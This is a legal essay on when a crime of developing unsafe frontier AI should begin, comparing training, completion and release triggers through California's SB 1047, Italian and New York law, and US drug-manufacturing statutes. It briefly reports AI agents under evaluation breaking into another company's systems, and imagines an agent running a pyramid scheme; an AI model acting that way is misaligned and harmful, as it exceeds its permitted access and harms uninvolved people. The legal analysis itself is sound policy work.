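# Training or release: when a crime of unsafe frontier AI should begin

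## What would the offence punish, and when could it begin?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies build them at great expense. The governments that do regulate them mostly rely on safety plans, reporting duties and fines. In 2026 several legislators and legal writers proposed the harsher step of making developers of unsafe models criminally liable. Such a law must specify which act makes the developer guilty. It could be starting to train a model without adequate safeguards, finishing a model that proves dangerous, or releasing it. These acts can be months apart, and a model can do real harm in between.

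### From plan to release

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. A training run is the computation that produces these weights or changes them further. Before the first run, the developer chooses the size of the network, collects data, reserves many thousands of chips and often uses smaller models to forecast how the large one will score on standard measures. At this stage the developer has plans, data and hardware, but no model that could hurt anyone.

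Pretraining comes next and is usually the largest phase. The network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. This takes weeks or months. A model technically exists from the first step, but its weights are close to random and it can do nothing useful. It gains abilities as training continues, and the developer cannot fully predict which ones or when. Few people can be exposed to the model during pretraining, apart from the staff who handle it and anyone harmed by a thief who copies the weights.

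Reinforcement learning exposes more people to risk. The model attempts tasks, such as fixing software or operating a computer, and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts. The algorithm then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Because the model now takes actions, developers confine it to a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to have no connection to the outside world. If the sandbox fails, the model can reach the computers of people who have nothing to do with its development.

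Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, and tests some of them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that company policies typically schedule tests during training, before deployment and after it. The policies also set conditions for halting development when precautions fall short. Testing also carries risks, because testers may switch off some of the safeguards that would apply to customers to find the limits of a model's abilities.

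Many developers then put the model to internal use, meaning work inside the company beyond training and testing. Employees may have it write code or run experiments, often with access to company systems and the internet. The model is released when people outside the company can use it. A developer can still withdraw a model it offers through an app or a paid connection to its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published, since anybody may have kept a copy. Training may continue after release, and the next version may begin as a further run on the same weights.

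### What a prosecutor would have to prove

To convict someone of a serious crime, a prosecutor must generally prove both a prohibited act (*actus reus*) and a mental element (*mens rea*), which is what the accused intended, knew or consciously disregarded. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) illustrates the difference with an old English case. A husband named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. The wife had performed the fatal act, but she did not know about the poison and was not convicted. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child, although he had not given the child the apple himself.

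The mental element is the difficult part of a case against an AI developer. Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to make lots of money, and later finds that it has organised an illegal pyramid scheme. The developer built the agent but neither intended nor foresaw the scheme, so on a traditional analysis is not guilty. The user did not intend it either, and the agent is not a legal person. Just Security, a law and policy site, similarly concludes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers where a statute requires proof that they acted knowingly or willfully.

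That reasoning applies to crimes the model carries out. It is much weaker if the prohibited act is the developer's own decision to train without required safeguards, because a company can hardly claim that it could not foresee its own decision. Legislators can also lower the mental element. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a bill from two US senators would make developers criminally liable for lacking reasonable safeguards if they "knew, or had reason to know" of an agent's hacking capabilities. A developer could then be guilty even if it had overlooked an ability that an attentive company would have noticed.

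Strict liability goes further by removing the mental element from at least one part of the offence. In many countries, for example, a driver who misreads the speedometer is still guilty of speeding. In civil law, strict liability concerns who pays for damage. A July 2026 model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, would hold frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, however careful they had been. Its rules for dividing the cost among several developers are those of a compensation scheme, which does not impose prison sentences.

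The prosecution must normally prove each element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Courts do not reason in percentages, but if the evidence made it 70 per cent likely that a model could have helped someone build a biological weapon, a civil court could find against the developer and a criminal court should acquit.

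Civil penalties are a middle option. The government sues for money, generally under a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case and without a conviction. California's SB 1047, a frontier AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, relied mainly on civil penalties.

### Why use criminal law at all?

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A criminal court can also restrain a company, for instance by ordering it to withdraw a model, and can make it build a compliance programme under supervision. Slabe, a former lawyer who led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, published the argument in Tech Policy Press in August 2026. A month earlier, AI agents under internal evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a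 company that hosts AI models. Instead of suing, Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. This was commercially sensible, but it meant that no court examined OpenAI's precautions.

Slabe thinks a criminal court could not have done so either, since "no criminal offense squarely fits the conduct". Human hackers would have committed several crimes. US law holds a corporation liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit, while English law holds it liable for crimes a senior manager commits while acting within his or her authority. Both require a human being with a guilty mind. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by treating an AI system as if it were an employee. Slabe objects that a company's guilt would then not depend on how good its safeguards were. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from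 patterns of harmful behaviour, and prosecutors would have to apply crimes written for people to a machine's conduct.

Slabe's alternative copies the UK's 2023 offence of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused harm above a set threshold. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. "Deployed" would include internal use, so a company could be guilty before any public release.

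The reversed burden of proof is the strongest feature of the proposal, because the company holds the records of what it did. Slabe also rejects strict criminal liability, arguing that US courts have largely confined it to regulatory crimes with modest penalties and that convicting a careful company would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries. But the offence requires harm, so a company could train an extremely dangerous model with no precautions and commit no crime until something went wrong. It is also unclear whether the offence would cover the July agents, because they were being tested and a test may not count as putting a system to use. Slabe's assurance that a responsible lab "would have little to worry about" depends on what courts would accept as reasonable in a field with few settled standards.

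### Three triggers and a dilemma

The trigger is the act or moment at which criminal liability begins. Under a start trigger, liability begins when a developer starts a training run in breach of the law. Under a completion trigger, it begins when training ends and a finished model exists. Under a release trigger, it begins when the developer makes the model available to people outside the company.

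| Trigger | What exists by then | Harm that comes too early for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Plans, data, chips and any safety documents | None that the new model could cause |
| Completion | Finished weights, checkpoints and test results | Harm during training and checkpoint tests |
| Release | A product, with records of its testing and internal use | Harm during training, testing or internal use, and misuse of weights stolen before release |

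An offence that begins earlier can prevent more harm, but it leaves prosecutors with less evidence. They have no dangerous model to show a court when pretraining begins. They may have plenty of evidence by the time of release, but the model may already have done damage. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the Yale Journal on Regulation, considers liability after the event inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, and wants public bodies or independent experts to check developers' work beforehand. This supports acting early, though it supports inspection more directly than prison sentences.

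Legislators can ease the problem of proof by changing what they punish. A safeguards offence punishes training or releasing a model without required precautions, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. The prosecutor can prove it from the company's files, even on the first day, but a court might punish someone over a model that would have been harmless. An endangerment offence punishes creating a risk, whether or not harm follows. It avoids punishing people over harmless models, but the prosecutor has to show that the risk was real. Each kind of offence can in principle be combined with any of the three triggers.

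### What the law already punishes

No criminal statute known to be in force in late 2026 makes training or releasing an unsafe frontier model an offence in itself. This finding is provisional because US state acts and the laws of other European and Asian countries may contain offences that have drawn little notice. The closest known statute is Italian.

Article 437-bis of Italy's Penal Code took effect on 30 September 2026. It punishes anyone who omits required safety or human oversight measures in the design, training, production or marketing of a "high-risk" AI system, if the omission endangers life or safety. The sentence is one to five years in prison, or two to eight if the omission endangers state security, according to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Gross negligence is also punishable, with a reduced sentence. Companies face fines and can lose licences and public contracts,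 although Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di “addestramento” dei sistemi di Ia* (2026) notes that the decree does not let courts bar them from carrying on business.

The 2025 law that authorised the decree covered only production, circulation and professional use, as Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* (2026) sets out. The government chose to add design and training in its draft of June 2026, and both remain in the final text.

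Even so, starting a training run does not complete the crime. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* classes it as an offence of concrete danger, so prosecutors must prove that the omission caused an actual danger, not just that there were gaps in the paperwork. Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that controls traffic lights, where the omission must have put somebody at risk but need not have caused a crash. A developer who trained such a system carelessly and then left it on a server would probably have committed no crime.

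Frontier models probably fall outside Article 437-bis for another reason. The "high-risk" category comes from the European Union's AI Act and depends largely on what a system is used for, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice. A general-purpose model has no single use, and the AI Act covers such models under separate rules. A company that built one into a traffic-control system could come within the article, but a lab would not do so merely by training or releasing the underlying model. The article is very new, and Italian courts may yet read it more widely.

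Elsewhere, the known measures are narrower or not yet law. In the UK, a House of Lords amendment would criminalise unsafe chatbots, but the law firm RPC saw "no immediate risk for AI developers" in its note *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). In the US Congress, the senators' hacking proposal was still a bill when MeriTalk reported on it. A proposal from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar was also still a bill when Tom's Hardware covered it in *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*. It comes much closer to a start trigger, with up to 20 years in prison for breaching a pause or ban on advanced AI development. In early November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described several competing safety proposals before Congress. Anthropic's own draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a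 federal judge to halt a model's release or use, but only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage.

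## What did California's SB 1047 require before training began?

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. It is a useful precedent for a start trigger because it gave developers one list of duties before training and another before they put a model to use. The Legislature amended the bill ten times before both houses passed the final wording, known as the enrolled text, in late August (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). Several amendments changed what a developer had to do, or swear to, before a model existed.

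### Which models and which harms

The bill applied to "covered models", which until 2027 meant models trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication), with computing power that cost over $100 million. Fine-tuning an existing covered model (training it further on new data) also created a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could revise the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

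*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, put the most advanced models of the day at roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the Legislature was writing rules for models that nobody was known to have built.

The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

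### Duties before the first run

Section 22603(a) required a developer, "before beginning to initially train a covered model", to protect the model against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification, with security that matched the risks. The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

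The main document SB 1047 required was a written safety and security protocol. The developer had to describe its precautions in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether it had followed them. It also had to say how it would test whether the model, or a modified version of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy of the protocol and send that copy to the state Attorney General, who could demand the full version.

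A court could check compliance with most of these duties on the first day of a training run, so legislators could fairly easily make breaching them a safeguards offence.

The final item on the list was vaguer, requiring the developer to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" to prevent its models from posing unreasonable risks. The protocol similarly had to contain precautions that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed such risks. Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of civil negligence, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The bill listed four considerations for judging it: the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

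All four concern the developer's conduct rather than the model's eventual abilities, so a court could in principle find a breach before training had finished. But comparing a developer with others is a weak test if the whole industry is careless. Serious crimes also usually require a more culpable mental state than ordinary carelessness.

No developer could have completed SB 1047's whole list of pre-training requirements before training began, because the list included reviewing the protocol every year and keeping a copy for as long as the model remained available plus five years. A civil court could treat these as continuing duties, but a criminal statute would have to separate the steps a developer must complete before training from those it must keep up afterwards, because the accused is entitled to know which omission was the crime and when it happened.

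### Duties before use or release

Section 22603(b) required the developer to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm before using it for anything other than training, "reasonable evaluation" or legal compliance, or making it available for commercial or public use. The developer also had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to it. Section 22603(c) prohibited such use or release if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

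The enrolled text would have covered most internal use, which an earlier version had left in doubt. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, pointed out in July that the bill then restricted only commercial or public use, so companies with in-house models could not tell whether the restriction applied to them. Under the enrolled text, a developer would have had to complete its assessment before employees used a new model to write company software.

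The prohibition did not cover training or testing, even of a model that the developer already knew to be dangerous. This is sensible, since somebody has to study dangerous models. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were under evaluation, so a similar prohibition would not have applied to them unless a court found the evaluation unreasonable. The Attorney General would have had to rely on the duties in section 22603(a) instead, perhaps by arguing that a secure sandbox was one of the "appropriate measures" the company should have taken before training. That argument would not have been available under a rule that applied only from use or release.

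### What a breach would have cost

The Attorney General could sue over a breach of these rules, but a breach was not a crime. For a first violation, section 22606 capped the main civil penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The cap rose to 30 per cent for later violations. For a training run that just reached the $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. A court could impose the penalty only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

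In *Guide to SB 1047*, a summary of the bill, the commentator Zvi described fines as available only where a violation caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Under the enrolled wording, fines would also have been available where a violation injured just one person or posed an imminent threat that had not yet hurt anybody.

A developer who began an enormous training run with no safety protocol would have broken the law immediately but owed no fine until harm occurred or was imminent. The penalty formula also suited the early duties poorly, because it based the fine on a percentage of the cost of the computing power "used to train" the model, which is close to nothing on the first day of a run.

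The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The enrolled text did not limit injunctions to violations that caused harm. But in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He considered this bar high but reachable. To halt a training run, the Attorney General would probably have needed some evidence of danger as well as proof that the protocol was missing.

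The bill's 16 April version allowed fines for any violation, but allowed injunctions, including orders to delete a model, only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The August amendments swapped these conditions. Calvin said the new limit on fines was a response to worries about premature enforcement.

The later arrangement suits early duties better, because an order to stop a training run or write a safety protocol can prevent harm, while a fine only punishes a harmless omission after it has happened. But it also weakened the incentive to comply, since a developer who expected nothing to go wrong could ignore the rules until the Attorney General noticed.

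### The perjury clauses

The spring 2024 drafts made it a crime to lie about a model, but not to train one. Under the April version, a developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" before training if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, meaning one that would make the bill's catastrophic harms much easier to cause. One way to qualify was to show that the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a smaller model that plainly lacked such capabilities, and would be no more capable in general. Most of the bill's other duties did not apply to exempt models.

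The developer had to certify the basis for its claim, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division. Developers without an exemption had to certify every year that they were complying with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign, also under penalty of perjury.

Perjury generally requires knowingly making a false statement, so an executive who sincerely but wrongly expected a model to be harmless would not have been guilty. The draft also protected a company that made a good-faith error about the exemption, as long as it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied with the other duties.

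This is an attractive way to make an early offence provable. The prosecutor has to show what an executive believed on the day of signing, not that the finished model is dangerous. Emails, forecasts and test results from smaller models may provide that evidence. But criminal punishment applies only to those who sign, so a company that trained a covered model without certifying anything would have faced only civil penalties.

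The April version also came closer than any later one to prohibiting training. It told developers to refrain from starting a run if there remained an unreasonable risk that somebody, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm. This clause too carried only civil penalties, and "refrain" was a poor choice of word. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the same word, in a clause on release, arguably required a developer only to try its best not to release a dangerous model. In June the committee turned the release clause into a flat prohibition. It deleted the training clause and relied instead on a duty to take reasonable measures against unreasonable risks.

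The committee removed the limited duty exemption at the same time, which ended the risk of perjury before training. Developers would still have had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but only once the model was in commercial or public use.

Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed perjury from the bill. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) linked the revisions to feedback from industry, most notably Anthropic, and reported that false statements would now carry only civil penalties. Wiener's office said that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause and that a civil penalty would be enough to deter lying to the government.

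The enrolled text probably did not provide that deterrent. It set no specific fine for a developer's false statement of compliance, and its main civil penalty required harm or an imminent risk. Calvin referred to existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency, which would presumably have still applied. Any punishment for lying would then have come from general law rather than the bill, which, as he put it, created "no new criminal liability".

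### How can a law define a model that nobody has trained?

A drafting problem remained through all these changes. The early duties applied to a developer about to train a covered model, but a covered model was one "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. No model meets that description on the day training starts. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of an earlier draft, already used the words "was trained using". The enrolled bill had the same problem in defining a developer as a person who "performs the initial training of a covered model", since nobody is doing that before training begins.

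A sensible court would probably have set this problem aside, because on the natural reading the duties applied to any training run that the developer planned to take over the threshold. Similarly, if a law requires a permit to build a bridge longer than 100 metres, the builder must apply before construction starts.

A developer's plans may change during training. One developer might plan a run of 8 × 10^25 operations, take none of the precautions because it does not need to, and then extend the run because the model is improving quickly. It would end up with a covered model without having complied "before beginning", when it had no reason to. Another might plan 2 × 10^26 operations, take no precautions and abandon the run a quarter of the way through. Because it never trained a covered model, it could argue that it broke no rule, although its conduct on the first day was what the Legislature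 wanted to prevent. A judge in a civil case might read the words broadly to serve their purpose, but criminal courts tend to resolve genuine doubts about a statute in favour of the accused, so both developers would have a respectable defence.

Section 22604 of the same bill had better wording, because its tests did not depend on a finished model. It required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check any customer who used resources that "would be sufficient to train a covered model" and to assess whether the customer intended to train one.

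New York's Assembly Bill A9449, which rewrites the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier developer partly by intention. The definition covers a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, a narrower law from 2025, has a similar definition. A company that abandons a large run halfway can therefore still be a frontier developer. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by dividing the work into stages.

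This fixes only half of the problem. A9449 still defines a frontier model as one that "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, a company that has only just started a run has not initiated the training of a frontier model, whatever it intends. A newcomer also cannot become a frontier developer until it begins training, which is too late for any duty it should have performed beforehand.

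The gap matters less in New York because A9449 does not make safeguards a condition of starting a training run. It mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. Civil penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state, but the statement only identifies the company, its owners and its contacts.

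A criminal statute that applied from the start of training would need clearer wording than either bill offers. It could forbid anyone to start a run they intend to take above 10^26 operations unless the required safeguards are in place, and separately forbid anyone to continue a run past that figure without them. The main evidence of intent would be the plan for the run, which a company that has reserved thousands of chips for months is likely to have in writing.

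Fine-tuning makes it harder to say what counts as a start. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that GPT-4's initial training used 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text). By comparison, it cited OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Under SB 1047, fine-tuning would have produced a new covered model only at 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the threshold for initial training. A developer could have made a safe model unsafe with far less computation, without restarting the duties that came before initial training. The rules on use and release would still have applied to the altered copy.

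### Objections, replies and the veto

The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, called the limited duty exemption a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities before training it, but could find out only by training it. The committee agreed that asking for an assessment of a model "before it exists" was confusing. It added that exempting some models above the threshold made little sense, since the bill treated all of them as risky.

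The Chamber exaggerated when it claimed that the rule prevented companies from training frontier models altogether. The exemption was optional, and a developer without one could still train if it took the listed precautions. The objection was stronger against the clause that forbade training while an unreasonable risk remained, because a developer could not test the model to check whether it was complying. That clause was also removed in June.

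The early testing requirements raised a similar difficulty. Until August, the protocol had to identify, before training, specific tests that would be enough to show that the model was acceptably safe. Calvin accepted that testing is iterative and that developers might not be able to specify the tests in advance. The amended bill required a testing procedure before training and records of the actual tests before use or release. It also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" because, Calvin explained, models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. By the time the bill passed, developers could do most of the remaining pre-training work without knowing how the model would turn out.

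Opponents also complained that the bill regulated a technology rather than its high-risk applications, and that developers would face harsh penalties for failing to foresee what others did with their models. The committee replied that the duties applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for a model, and broadly matched procedures these companies already claimed to follow. This is a good answer on cost, but the committee was less sure about the threshold. It conceded that models trained with more than 10^26 operations might prove harmless and that smaller ones might one day be dangerous, so it wanted regulators to be able to revise the figure.

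A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early precautions might prove unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI abilities improved suddenly. This is a better argument for early duties, at least light ones, than for early punishment.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 (Tech Policy Press, *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). His veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend on whether people were using a model in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was to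 which models the bill covered, not to when its duties began. But the two are hard to separate, because nobody knows how people will use a model when its training run begins, and a law that applies at that point can rely on little except the run's planned size and cost.

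## How does drug law separate making from distributing?

People go to prison under US drug law for all three triggers: buying ingredients, making a drug without distributing it, and selling it. A separate statute governs lawful medicines, and its main crimes begin only when a product enters commerce. Legislators could borrow from either branch for an AI offence, but both rely on facts about chemicals that are not always true of AI models.

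### Making, possessing and distributing

The central federal offence is in section 841(a) of Title 21 of the U.S. Code, which forbids anyone to "knowingly or intentionally" manufacture, distribute or dispense a controlled substance, or to possess one with intent to do so, except as the law authorises. Controlled substances are the drugs and immediate drug ingredients on five federal lists called schedules.

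Manufacturing an illegal drug is a crime even if nobody buys it. The definition of manufacture in section 802 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code covers producing, preparing, processing and even repackaging a drug, and it doesn't require a sale or an intention to sell. A chemist who makes heroin and locks it in a safe is guilty, and so is one who makes it for personal use.

"Production" includes planting, so a cannabis grower commits the offence months before the harvest. The grower already has a controlled substance by then, because the definition of marijuana includes growing plants and fertile seeds. A crime that began at the start of training would be different, because an AI developer has no dangerous model on the first day of pretraining.

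To distribute a drug also means to deliver it, and delivery includes an attempted transfer. A dealer can therefore commit the full offence even if the customer never gets the drug. An AI release offence with similar wording would cover a company that uploaded a model's weights to a public site, even if the site removed them before anyone downloaded them.

Congress generally set the same penalties for making and distributing a drug, depending on its type and weight. For a first offence involving a kilogram of heroin, the sentence is ten years to life, whether the accused made it, sold it or was holding it for sale. For 100 grams it is five to 40 years. If somebody dies or suffers serious injury from using the drug, the minimum rises to 20 years in both cases, but prosecutors do not have to prove any harm to win a conviction. An AI statute could use the same structure, with a basic offence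 of endangerment and a heavier sentence if a disaster follows.

Equal treatment has a few exceptions. A person who gives away a small amount of marijuana faces the lighter penalties for simple possession, and making drugs on federal property carries special fines. The contents list of the U.S. Code (2012) also includes a separate offence of endangering human life while illegally manufacturing a controlled substance. Drug laboratories can burn down or poison the neighbours, so Congress had a reason to punish dangerous production apart from any harm to customers.

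### Crimes that need no finished drug

Prosecutors can also act before anyone has made a drug. Section 841(c) makes it a crime to possess a "listed chemical" with intent to make a controlled substance, or to possess or supply one while "having reasonable cause to believe" that somebody will use it for that purpose. Listed chemicals are those the government has identified as ingredients or aids in drug production, and some are as ordinary as acetone and iodine.

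Section 843 of the U.S. Code applies a similar rule to equipment. Before 1993 it covered a few named items, such as three-neck flasks and tableting machines, and any other equipment specially designed or modified for making drugs. Possession was a crime only if the accused intended to make a drug. Congress then extended the offence to any equipment or material that may be used to make one, and allowed conviction where the accused had reasonable cause to believe it would be used illegally. Almost any laboratory owns such equipment, so guilt now depends on what the accused knew or should have realised about its use.

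Under section 846, the U.S. Code's *Attempt and conspiracy* (2024) provision, attempting or agreeing to commit any of these crimes carries the same penalties as completing it.

| Offence | What must exist | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A controlled substance | Life for large amounts; 20 years for smaller amounts of most schedule I and II drugs |
| Distribution | A controlled substance and an actual or attempted transfer | Generally the same |
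| Possession with intent | A controlled substance and a plan to make or distribute | Generally the same |
| Listed chemicals | An ingredient, with intent or reasonable cause to believe | 20 years for the most closely controlled chemicals, otherwise 10 |
| Equipment | Any usable equipment, with knowledge, intent or reasonable cause to believe | 4 years, or 10 for methamphetamine |
| Attempt | Intent and a substantial step | The same as for the completed crime |

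A person with a bottle of ephedrine but no methamphetamine can face the same 20-year maximum sentence as someone who has made a small batch of it. The appeals court in *U.S. v. Hyde* (vLex) explained that the listed-chemicals offence makes a separate crime of conduct that would otherwise be an attempt.

Section 841(c) also forbids dividing chemical shipments into small units to avoid record-keeping rules. New York's method of counting computing power guards against similar splitting in AI training. Businesses registered to handle controlled substances must look for suspicious orders and report them to the Drug Enforcement Administration. SB 1047 would have placed a similar duty on companies that rent out computing clusters, requiring them to check their largest customers.

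### How far must an attempt go?

Judge Howard (2008), in *United States of America v. Diana Piesak*, upheld a conviction for attempted manufacture although nobody had made any drug. Piesak, a pharmacy student in Massachusetts, had tried ecstasy, liked it and decided to make her own. Federal agents searched her home and found chemicals, laboratory equipment and a binder with nearly 100 pages of instructions. She had complained to a supplier that a hotplate did not get hot enough. She had also thrown some of her chemicals away by a roadside after the local police called her about something else.

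Piesak argued that this was only preparation, because the chemicals were still sealed and she had not built a working laboratory. The court disagreed. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it, which is more than preparation but less than the finished crime. She had admitted the intent. She had also studied the recipes, tested the equipment and, at one point, possessed all the necessary chemicals. She received 18 months in prison.

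The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses stricter wording in its model jury instruction. *Controlled Substance—Attempted Distribution or Manufacture* requires that the accused's actions "unequivocally demonstrate" that the crime will take place unless something independent interrupts it. A jury might still have convicted Piesak under that test, but her decision to throw away some of the chemicals would have given her lawyer a stronger argument.

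Having the chemicals may not be enough for a conviction. In *State of Missouri v. Dennis Max O'Brien*, Judge Spinden reversed the convictions of a man who had the usual ingredients for methamphetamine. The state had no evidence that O'Brien planned to make the drug with them or knew how. But in Piesak's case, the prosecution had a confession and a binder. An AI company that owns thousands of chips is like O'Brien in that it has the materials, but a prosecutor has no evidence of what it plans to make until they find the plan for the training run. That plan will usually describe a lawful product.

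Tennessee has an offence that is closer to a start trigger. In *State of Tennessee v. Zachary David Strickland* (2016), the Tennessee Court of Criminal Appeals upheld a conviction for "initiation of a process intended to result in the manufacture of methamphetamine". The trial court had sentenced the defendant to ten years in prison. A person commits this crime by beginning the process, even if it produces nothing, but the prosecution must still prove which product the accused intended.

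All these rules work because chemistry is predictable. An expert at Piesak's trial said making ecstasy was a matter of following directions, and calculated that Piesak had enough of one ingredient for 800 to 1,600 doses. Courts also base sentences on such forecasts. In *U.S. v. Havens*, the appeals court allowed a trial judge to estimate how much methamphetamine a defendant could have produced from his chemicals if he had obtained the missing ingredients and equipment.

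### What must the maker know?

The prosecution must prove that the substance was controlled and that the accused had the required knowledge about it. For a listed drug, a laboratory test is usually enough to prove the first point. That point is harder to prove for an analogue, which resembles a listed drug but is not itself on the schedules. In 1986, Congress passed a law on analogues, which closed a loophole that had let chemists alter a molecule slightly and sell the result as legal.

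A substance counts as an analogue if its chemical structure and its effect on the nervous system are both substantially similar to those of a drug in schedule I or II. The effect condition is also met if the seller claims or intends the substance to have such an effect. The statute lists structure and effect separately, but in the Supreme Court case *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the government accepted that it had to prove both. The law treats an analogue as a schedule I drug if the accused intended people to consume it.

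According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, McFadden supplied a video store in Charlottesville, Virginia, with "bath salts", powders with effects similar to those of cocaine and methamphetamine. He often labelled them "not for human consumption". The jury convicted him of distributing analogues and of conspiracy. The appeals court held that the only intent the crime required was that people consume the powders. The Supreme Court rejected this reading because section 841(a) requires the accused to know that he is dealing with "a controlled substance".

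The Court held that prosecutors can prove this knowledge in either of two ways. They can show that the accused knew the substance was controlled, even if he didn't know what it was. A courier who knows that the white powder he carries is on the schedules is guilty even if he can't name it. Or they can show that the accused knew what the substance was, or knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know that the law controlled it. Someone who knowingly sells heroin is guilty even if he never read the schedules.

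Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but not with the second route. He argued that knowing the name of a little-known drug does not prove that a person knows it is controlled. He gave the example of dextromethorphan and hydrocodone, both cough suppressants that people also take for pleasure, and asked how many readers could say that hydrocodone is the controlled one.

The case was about distribution, but the word "knowingly" also applies to manufacture in the same sentence of the statute. A maker therefore needs the same knowledge as a seller to be guilty. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether the faulty instruction had affected the verdict, and did not decide whether McFadden was innocent.

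### Lawful medicines and the testing exemption

Most pharmaceutical companies are never prosecuted under section 841(a), because their products are not controlled or because they hold the necessary registration. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act matters more to them. Section 331 lists the prohibited acts for food and medicines, beginning with the "introduction or delivery for introduction into interstate commerce" of an adulterated or misbranded product. Another paragraph prohibits the same acts for new drugs that violate section 355, which requires government approval.

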